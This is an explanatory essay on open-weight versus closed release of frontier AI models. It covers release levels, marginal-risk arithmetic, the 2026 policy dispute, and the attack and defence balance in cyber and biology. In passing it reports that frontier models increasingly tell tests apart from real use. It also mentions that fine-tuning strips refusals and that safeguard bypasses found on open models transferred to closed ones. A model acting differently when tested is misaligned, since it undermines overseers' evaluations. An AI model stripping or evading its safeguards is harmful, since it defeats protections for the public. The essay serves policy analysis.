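# Open and closed development of frontier AI models, and what executives claim about superintelligence

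## Open and closed models: what is released, and how the dispute began

A company that has trained an AI model can let anyone download it, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three Chinese companies, have made theirs available for download. People have argued over which approach is right since at least 2019, when OpenAI released a language model in stages. The argument is mostly about frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. Company leaders on both sides now also bring up superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work.

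### Weights, and how people change them

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. During training, software runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters (nearly all of them weights), and its files total 1.51 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Anyone with those files and the comparatively short code for running them has the model.

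Developers train and run models using processing capacity called compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so when a developer publishes them, others can get the model without paying to develop it.

The weights can also change after the first round of training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, and it needs far less compute than the original run. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or speakers of a minority language might do so to make it handle their language. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

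How far can later training move a model? Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives one indication. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the stage that follows the first broad one. On ExploitBench, which measures skill at turning software flaws into working attacks, the score went from 24.4 to 54.4. (That was the developer's own effort, with a developer's resources. It is no guide to what an amateur could manage with the same files.)

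Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so anyone who can query a model often enough can copy some of its abilities, even if the company keeps the weights secret.

### What a download allows

The usual alternative to a download is an API, a paid connection through which a customer's program sends text to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. Apps like ChatGPT work similarly, through a chat window. The customer never gets a copy of the weights, and the developer can inspect, limit or refuse any request.

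A person with a model's weights can run it without the developer's servers, even on a machine with no internet connection, so that data such as patient records never leave the building. They can examine its internal computations as it runs, which outside researchers can rarely do through an API. They can also fine-tune it for any purpose, compress it into a smaller file with some loss of quality, keep using the same version after the developer stops offering it, and pass copies on. Hugging Face, the website where many developers post their weights, lists three fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions of *GLM-5.3*.

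Most of a developer's safeguards against misuse stop working once a user downloads the model. These safeguards include refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and account bans. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them. The other safeguards depend on people using the model through the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy that someone runs elsewhere.

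Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. When a closed model has a flaw, its developer can fix it for every customer by updating its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but, as Bengio and colleagues note, it can't guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and businesses that have built products on the old version inherit its flaws. The developer also can't withdraw a model after releasing it. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but determined users will find the files elsewhere.

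Many people can't make much use of what a download permits in principle. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes to run, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls the hardware hurdle brutal. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on people's resources, how usable the model is and whether it suits their needs. Many users of a large open-weight model rent it from a hosting company through an API, as they would a closed one. Willison counted nine providers offering GLM-5.2 the day after its weights came out. Any of these hosts can monitor and ban its customers, but a banned customer can try the other eight, which is a large part of what distinguishes this arrangement from renting a closed model.

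### The range between closed and open

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range of ways to release a model. The current form of this idea comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), written at Hugging Face. Solaiman sorted the release methods of systems that developers publicised from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and research, but their risks are harder to control. Solaiman described the underlying tension as one between sharing power through openness and limiting harm by keeping systems closed, and people are still arguing about it.

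One of the six levels is an odd fit. Staged release is a schedule more than a degree of access, and Solaiman acknowledged that GPT-2, the standard example, had since become simply downloadable. Bengio and colleagues leave staging out of their own list and split the other levels more finely, into seven. Their examples follow, except in the last row, where GPT-J is Solaiman's:

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
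|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study the training, within licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
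| Fully open | All of this without restriction | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The first four rows are what people usually call closed models.

A developer can also limit downloads of the weights to approved people. Solaiman thought this an unreliable technical barrier, since approved users can share the files with colleagues and the developer can't monitor this. Weights can leak even when a model is only offered as a hosted service. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion this way in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

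### Why most open models are not open source

Many people, including developers, call any model they can download "open source", but the term has an older and stricter meaning. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, traces it to two software traditions. The free software movement of the 1980s held on ethical grounds that users should control the programs they run. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, made the more practical argument that openness produces better software, and it maintains the definition that most programmers accept.

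That definition had to be adapted for AI because a model has no source code in the ordinary sense. Source code is what a programmer edits to change a normal program, and the nearest equivalent for a model is the whole recipe that produced its weights. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition keeps the old freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking. It therefore also requires the developer to supply the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

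Most models fail on the data requirement, which is also the most criticized part of the definition. Developers must fully describe the training data but don't always have to release it. Some critics think nobody can properly reproduce or check a system without all the data it was trained on. In the answers it published as *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the initiative replied that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, because the law often lets developers train on material they may not share, such as medical records.

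Even the milder rule excludes nearly every well-known model. When volunteers tried the definition out, a handful of systems passed, among them Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the institute Ai2, and Google's older T5. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The initiative says these results are not certifications, and the models are now old. More recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. Complete releases do exist (Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code), but the fully open models Lambert lists are for research, and none appears in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases. Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent, privacy, competition and worries about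 misuse as reasons developers hold back data and training code.

Licences are the other obstacle. GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use either the MIT or the Apache licence, both standard in software, which let people do almost anything with a model. Other licences attach conditions. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Llama 4's licence has branding rules. Courts have tested few of these terms. Even a permissive licence doesn't make a model open source. Half of the ten most used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's survey had licences that the initiative approves, but the initiative warns in its commentary, *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), that this doesn't necessarily mean the models meet its definition.

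On May 29, 2026, digital ministers of the G7 countries approved four non-binding labels for how openly AI models are released. The two stricter labels are "Open Source AI with Open Data" and "Open Source AI", and only the second lets the developer leave out training data that it cannot legally or technically share. The other two cover models released without their training code and data. "Open Weights AI" has an open source licence, while "Weights Available AI" has a licence with restrictions. Under these labels, GLM-5.2 would be open weights and Kimi K3 only weights available. Most people call both open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download the weights, usually without the training data or full training code. The term has this broader meaning in most of the debate about safety, where what matters is who can obtain the weights.

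### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. Between stages, OpenAI and outside partners studied how people might misuse it. Researchers disagreed about this staged release. Developers had mostly published their language models before then. Solaiman found that restricted release became more common afterwards, and that by 2022 the models still being published tended to have fewer than six billion parameters, while large companies generally did not publish their more powerful ones. Caution and commercial interest may each explain part of this change.

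Meta moved back toward releasing weights in February 2023 with LLaMA. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but copies were circulating on file-sharing networks within about a week, roughly as Solaiman had predicted for gated downloads. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for general use under its own licence.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, bringing open-weight models close to the frontier. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that it performed comparably on a number of tests to o1, OpenAI's closed model of the same kind. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2.

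Three large Chinese releases followed in the middle of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on June 13 and to everyone on June 16. Moonshot AI set a release date for Kimi K3, posted a countdown and billed the model as the "world's first open 3T-class model". "3T" stands for three trillion parameters, though the actual count is 2.8 trillion. Moonshot released the weights at the end of July, as promised.

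Z.ai released GLM-5.3 differently, in stages. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.ai presented the model on August 14 but held back the weights, saying they would follow two weeks later after additional safety evaluation. According to KIberblick, Z.ai's reason was that the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned. Z.ai released the weights on August 28, under a more restrictive licence than GLM-5.2's. This staged release took two weeks, compared with nine months for the earlier one.

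### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

Much of the argument is about models that don't exist yet. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an early survey of the debate that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening later ones that could pose greater risks. People's views on openness can therefore depend a good deal on how capable they expect later models to become.

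Superintelligence is the older of the two ideas. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

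The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now standard definition of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that no human can beat does not meet this definition, because it excels in only one domain. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would be made of and whether it would be conscious.

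Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A machine that could do every desk job about as well as a competent professional would be AGI, but it would fall well short of what Good and Bostrom had in mind. A machine that proved theorems better than any mathematician but couldn't plan a holiday would be neither. There is no agreed test for either term, so speakers can use both loosely, and some executives use "superintelligence" for things much closer to AGI.

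### Three questions in dispute

CSET points out that the benefits and risks of open models both arise because anyone can obtain, inspect and alter the weights. People who agree on that still disagree about access, misuse and power.

The dispute over access is about who gets to use, study and adapt strong models, and on whose terms. Bengio and colleagues give the case for release, which is that groups that could never afford to train a model can build on one that somebody else paid for. But many of these groups also lack the compute and data to do much with a very large model they download, so it is unclear how much they gain over buying cheap access to a closed one.

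The question about misuse is how much risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already pose, usually called marginal risk. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called the benefits of open AI "overwhelming" and said that closed systems, which he expects will soon filter everything people read, are more dangerous than the imagined catastrophes. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, accepted that open-sourcing had done a lot of good for most software, but argued that the risks of open-sourcing some highly capable models in the near future could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

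The dispute is also about who should control the technology. Lambert asks how anyone can trust one group to govern it safely. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, has accused lobbyists for large companies of playing up the dangers because some of those companies would rather not compete with open models. David Evan Harris, whom CSET lists among the opponents of release, also thinks it important that no single entity act as gatekeeper, but he opposes releasing models without safeguards because, he argues, nobody can yet contain the risk.

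## Arguments about misuse: added risk, irreversible release, and attack against defence

People who want to write malware or grow a dangerous virus can already get help from search engines, textbooks and many AI models. Most of the dispute about misuse is over how much more a newly published model helps them, and whether defenders can make better use of it than attackers can.

### The early case for caution

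*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the Centre for the Governance of AI's case against publishing some future models. Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 probably did not pose extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, but that the next generation might.

Part of their argument is that running a model costs far less than training it. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Serving millions of customers is still expensive, but an attacker may need only a few good answers, such as one critical flaw in the software that runs a power grid. Published weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers had used two open models to develop a way around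 safeguards that also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Seger and colleagues recommended that developers hold back the riskiest models at first and give vetted researchers and auditors access by other means. Publishing those models might become safe later, as society's defences improved.

### Six steps for estimating added risk

A model that can explain how a virus spreads sounds alarming until one remembers that Wikipedia explains it too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method of estimating marginal risk around this point. They worked through its six steps for two threats:

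| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, small groups or states looking for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups targeting people they know or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
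| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own scans, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way | Non-experts can use models fine-tuned to depict a specific person; several real cases of harm |
| 5. Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use the same tools and have better access to their own systems | Hard, since the models run on a phone; platforms can still act against distribution |
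| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People can go on misusing models already released, however safe later ones are |
| Added risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Nobody can recall the weights under either threat, yet the results are very different. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for "the risk of open models".

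Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. But it can't show by itself whether open models increase the risk. The approach caught on, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk.

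The software column is out of date because it describes models from before 2024, long before GLM-5.3 and its skill at turning flaws into working attacks. Steps four and six need to be redone for a model like that. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method covers only threats somebody has thought of, and that it can't weigh added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of not releasing.

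### An example with invented figures

Suppose that 100 groups in the world can and would attempt some serious attack, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.01, or one a year. If a developer then publishes a model's weights and each group's chance rises to 1.3%, the expected number rises to 1.3 a year. The marginal risk of the release is the difference, 0.3 attacks a year, or three per decade. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the release raises the chance of at least one success in a year from about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) to about 73% (1 − 0.987^100).

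Many arguments about marginal risk are about one of these numbers. If the groups can already use a closed model that has raised their chance to 1.25%, the release adds only 0.05 attacks a year. If the release also brings in 50 new groups that couldn't have tried before, the total is 150 × 0.013, or 1.95 attacks a year, nearly double the number before the release. If defenders use the same model to stop a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded, 1.3 falls to 0.975, slightly lower than before the release. All three could be true of the same model, for different threats.

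### Small increases that accumulate

Bengio and colleagues object in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a substantial increase in total risk, even when each one seems acceptable. If five releases each raise the risk by 10% over its previous level, the expected number of attacks in the example above goes from 1 a year to about 1.61 (1.1 multiplied by itself five times), an increase of 61%.

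Whether anyone notices depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two, the world before modern AI (such as the technology of 2023) and the riskiest models already available. At the fifth release, a developer would report 61% added risk using the first baseline but 10% using the second. The paper found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

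The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter version of the argument. It points out that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of any release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies adding 1% each in a month add about 10% between them. One reply, also using invented figures, worked through a case with three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence and a 10% chance of making it safe enough, and the first to succeed decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third can truthfully claim to have added less than three percentage points to the risk of a disaster that was already very likely.

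The arithmetic holds only if each release adds risk to the ones before it and defences don't improve enough between releases to cancel each 10%. A second model with the same abilities as the first may add very little. So the objection doesn't prove that total risk is rising, but it does show that nobody can tell from a series of marginal comparisons whether it is, and that somebody should keep track of the total.

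### Why waiting can be worth something

Developers can't take back published weights, and this changes how confident they ought to be before publishing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe the asymmetry: a developer can open a closed model later, but can't close an open one. (Z.ai itself developed the framework, together with the safety organisation Concordia AI.)

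Economists would say that keeping the weights closed has option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, restates the usual rule that a positive expected return is generally not enough to justify taking an irreversible step now when its outcome is uncertain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it brings the world 10 units of benefit, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does 30 units of harm. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so a developer who could only choose between now and never should publish.

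Now suppose that six months of testing would reveal whether the model is harmless, but the delay would reduce the benefit of publishing from 10 units to 8. If the developer tests first and publishes only a harmless model, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 units. Waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than 7.5 units.

This example overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes the tests always give the right answer. Real tests can be wrong, and Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Delay may also have large drawbacks, since researchers, small companies and defenders go without the model in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* draws on the investment literature to caution that waiting only counts as an option if there is a meaningful decision to make later. A company that never intends to publish isn't waiting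 in this sense.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 comes closer. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model before the company gave anyone else access.

No widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had occurred by February 2026, when *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warned against mistaking this for evidence of safety. That warning goes a little far, because the lack of misuse is some evidence about the models already released. But Seger and colleagues were worried about more capable models, and the good record of weaker ones is little evidence about those.

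### When a rival publishes first

In the option example, waiting is better because it avoids a loss of 30. If a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model next week, the cautious developer has given up the benefits of release without avoiding the loss.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists what would have to be true for a rival's less protected model to make a company's own model harmless. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They add that accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, increase with the number of people using risky models, whichever company released one first. They also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline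 cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. If every AI company may relax its safeguards to match the least careful one, that company sets the standard for the industry.

Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding it gives the attackers a head start.

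Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers take six months on average to find a substitute and hospitals take two years, with a constant chance of success at any moment. After one year, about 86% of the attackers and 39% of the hospitals have a substitute. Publishing the model on the first day would have given it to everyone, so at that point it would have made a difference only to the 14% of attackers and 61% of hospitals still without a substitute.

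Commey doesn't conclude from this that release is better. Some people misuse a model only because it is available and would never look for a substitute. Hospitals may not have the staff to use the weights. An irreversible loss can outweigh everything else. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a period of access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, so the useful question about a particular model is who would soon get an equivalent anyway.

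### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

These arguments drew public attention in July 2026, amid reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on July 24. More than 270 had signed by August 3, according to Microsoft, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but the arguments can be judged separately from that interest.

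The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Besides an argument about concentrated power, it makes two arguments for releasing them anyway. One is that attackers will use advanced AI whatever happens, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. The other is that closed models aren't inherently safe, because outsiders can breach or misuse them, and they can fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. If a whole economy depends on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure.

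Anthropic didn't sign. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had criticised the company. By July 28, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied in a statement on the company's website.

Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, he argued, since the people who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. What he wants is mandatory safety testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. He thinks this would need to be global, with China taking part. (His larger worry is about authoritarian governments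 getting ahead in AI, and for that he favours controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.)

He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely" and gave biology as his example.

The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested, since neither wants to ban all open-weight models and both want testing. They disagree about when evidence is needed: the letter asks for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants evidence about a model's risks before release. The timing matters most for open models, because a harm may be discovered only when it's too late to withdraw the model. But a mandatory test is only meaningful if a model can fail it, and if failing blocks release, the developer can't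 publish the weights. Amodei's position therefore rules out a ban on open weights as a category but allows bans on particular models.

The single-point-of-failure argument is partly right. Thieves who stole a closed model's weights could strip its safeguards just as they could with an open one, and defenders wouldn't have a copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they report research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Open models don't remove the dependence on a few models, however. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open base models, the applications share the same flaws and can fail together. Resilience seems to depend on having several independently built models, whether open or closed.

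### Attack and defence in software

The letter relies on the history of open-source software, where publication has often helped defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues agree about the history and explain it with five questions from two earlier researchers, Shevlane and Dafoe. The questions are whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can absorb and use it, how many extra people will help to find solutions, whether good solutions exist, and how easily those solutions spread. For ordinary software the answers favour publishing, because attackers can find flaws without help, a patch usually solves the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone.

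Developers often can't identify the cause of a flaw in an AI model itself, and their fixes tend to be partial. A patch for a web browser protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and someone who wants that ability will keep the old version. This is why Seger and colleagues tentatively expect publishing capable models to favour attackers.

But the letter's main claim about defenders concerns the use of models to find and fix flaws in other software, which can be patched. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a competition, run by the US defence research agency DARPA and completed in August 2025, in which autonomous systems found, exploited and patched flaws in real open-source projects.

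The balance between attack and defence depends on whether AI speeds up both sides. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats software flaws as a queue, where new flaws arrive and leave when someone patches them. When AI made both attack and defence four times as fast, the long-run size of the queue didn't change, because flaws both arrived and left faster. When only the attackers had AI, the queue grew substantially. This is the letter's argument in mathematical form, and it supports the claim that defenders shouldn't have worse tools than attackers, but it doesn't show that defenders need public weights. A developer could give defenders access to a closed model first, as in one of Commey's four policies, although it would then have to decide who counts as a defender.

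Defenders also need more than access to the model. A related paper, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), identifies finding flaws and patching them as two separate bottlenecks, so a defender who gets much better at finding flaws but not at patching them only has a longer list of known problems. Flaws that go unpatched for unusually long can account for most of the attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that organisations with old systems and little money face stronger attackers but can't absorb AI defences. A downloadable frontier model is little help to a small hospital that can't take its records system offline to install a patch, but it may greatly help criminals who want to hold the hospital to ransom.

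Contests between AI agents provide some direct evidence on the balance between attack and defence. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 of them, in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws while attacking agents gained initial access to 28.3%. Defence's lead was no longer statistically significant once the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, as real defenders must. The paper calls the result an equilibrium.

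*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) is less optimistic. It cites recent predictions that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, and concludes that defenders must attack their own systems with the same kind of agents before attackers do. Even on this view, defenders need strong models. A rough balance between attack and defence in software is therefore plausible for organisations that can patch quickly, but slower ones are likely to suffer whether or not developers publish the next model's weights.

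### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence takes years. He gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case for defence, and considers even that a multi-year task.

If he is right about the attacker's side, the answers to the five questions are very different here. People can't download a patch against a new disease. Somebody has to identify the pathogen, develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. A better model might shorten the research, but it won't do much to speed up manufacturing or delivery, and neither will giving the same model to thousands more defenders. Some defences work in advance. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make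 DNA to order, which could stop an attacker before any outbreak. They treat such measures as part of a society's resilience, and argue that a model may be acceptable to publish in a resilient society but too dangerous to publish in a less resilient one.

The usual reply is that information was never the main obstacle. Building a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and tacit skills, such as recognising by eye that a culture has gone wrong, which people learn at a laboratory bench and can't easily write down. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet. They add that information might not be a major barrier, and that stronger measures may be possible at later steps towards an attack. In the invented example, a model that answers every factual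 question could leave each group's chance at 1% if the groups would fail in the laboratory anyway.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a model's knowledge of virology as proof of danger, but a weaker reason to stop worrying. Both studies measured access to information and used models much less capable than today's. A model that can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong may replace some of the missing skill. How much it replaces is a question for experiments that measure what models add to an attacker's abilities. The difficulty of getting materials may not reliably stop an attacker either. Seger and colleagues describe a tester who, before GPT-4's release, used it to come up with a new molecule and order it for delivery to the tester's home.

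The reply is also most convincing when applied to amateurs. A trained biologist already has the laboratory skill, can get supplies through ordinary channels, and may lack only the specialised knowledge that a model could provide. Few such people would want to start a pandemic, but a single person who did might be enough to cause one.

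## Arguments about concentrated power

Many supporters of open weights fear that too few people will have a strong model, whereas people who worry about misuse fear that too many will. These supporters may be worried about any of three dangers, and publishing weights does more to address some than others.

Market power is a seller's ability to charge customers more, or treat them worse, because they have nowhere else to go. Political power is power over citizens or other states, which somebody could gain by using AI to run an army or a police force. A company can have a lot of market power without any prospect of ruling a country. People also worry about control of the strongest AI, because a single system, or whoever directs it, might become so capable that nobody else could stop it.

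### How a free alternative limits prices

An open-weight model limits what the seller of a better closed model can charge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed model's work on some task is worth $50 to a customer. An open model does the task less well, producing a result worth $40, and costs $2 to run. The customer gains $38 by using the open model, so the closed model's seller can't charge more than $12. Without the open model, the seller could charge up to $50. If the open model were much weaker and its result worth only $10, the limit would be $42. Open models don't limit prices in this way for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

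In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson expects a handful of sellers to raise AI prices to what customers are willing to pay if no open-weight models hold prices down. Alderson would pay ten times today's prices "without thinking twice". The July letter signed by Nvidia and others says that customers who can run a model themselves avoid getting locked into one provider.

Customers can also lose access to what they need for their own research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed it after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it, and warns of a "permissioned frontier" where scientists can do leading work only by joining one of a few companies.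 Open weights let scientists study a model without asking permission. But Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and free access to existing weights doesn't help much with that cost. Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons shared by universities, companies and the public, but admits that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest labs.

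Open weights can also shift market power to chip suppliers. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accepts that having many models may reduce concentration, but points out that Nvidia benefits when training is spread among many developers and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

### Bostrom on openness and the race to advanced AI

In 2017, two years before GPT-2, Bostrom considered the longer-term effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas, rather than releasing weights. He judged it by its effect on two problems: getting an advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

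If all developers have the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between them are in compute and data. More of them will be near the front, so it's less likely that one will monopolise the benefits. This was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But a close race is dangerous too. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead can afford the wait, while one with a one-month lead would lose first place, perhaps to somebody less careful. Safety measures that make a system slower cause the same difficulty. (Publishing weights probably tightens the race less than publishing methods, because a competitor who downloads a model still has to work out how to train the next one.)

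Bostrom expected openness to make influence over advanced AI more closely match the existing distribution of wealth and political power, since money buys compute and governments can partly control it. Some people would prefer that to seeing one lucky laboratory in charge. But he thought openness would make a small group more likely to gain control of the future if enough hardware already exists and only one last idea is missing. Suppose one group has 1,000 researchers and 100 other groups have ten each. If every group works in secret and has to discover everything itself, Bostrom says the odds of winning rise faster than group size. He gives no exact rule, but if the odds were proportional to the square of size, the big group would win about 99% of the time. If everyone publishes and the winner only has to add the last idea, the odds are roughly proportional to size, and one of the small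 groups wins about half the time.

Bostrom was sceptical of the hope that many AIs would keep each other under control. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to help other hominid species. Open development may also lead more developers to build AIs from the same template, and so with the same flaws. He could imagine AIs competing to serve people as companies do, but companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without one, people might hope for safety by siding with a strong power, as small principalities did in seventeenth-century Europe.

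A balance of power protects people even less when attack is much easier than defence. Suppose ten independent groups could each make a devastating organism, and each has a 0.1% chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 1%. With 1,000 such groups, it is about 63%, and the groups that hold back can't undo a release by another group.

Bostrom tentatively judged that a closer race would be bad on balance for humanity's survival. But he saw a benefit in letting outsiders examine advanced systems, because developers can probably fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability.

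### How a few people could use AI to seize a state

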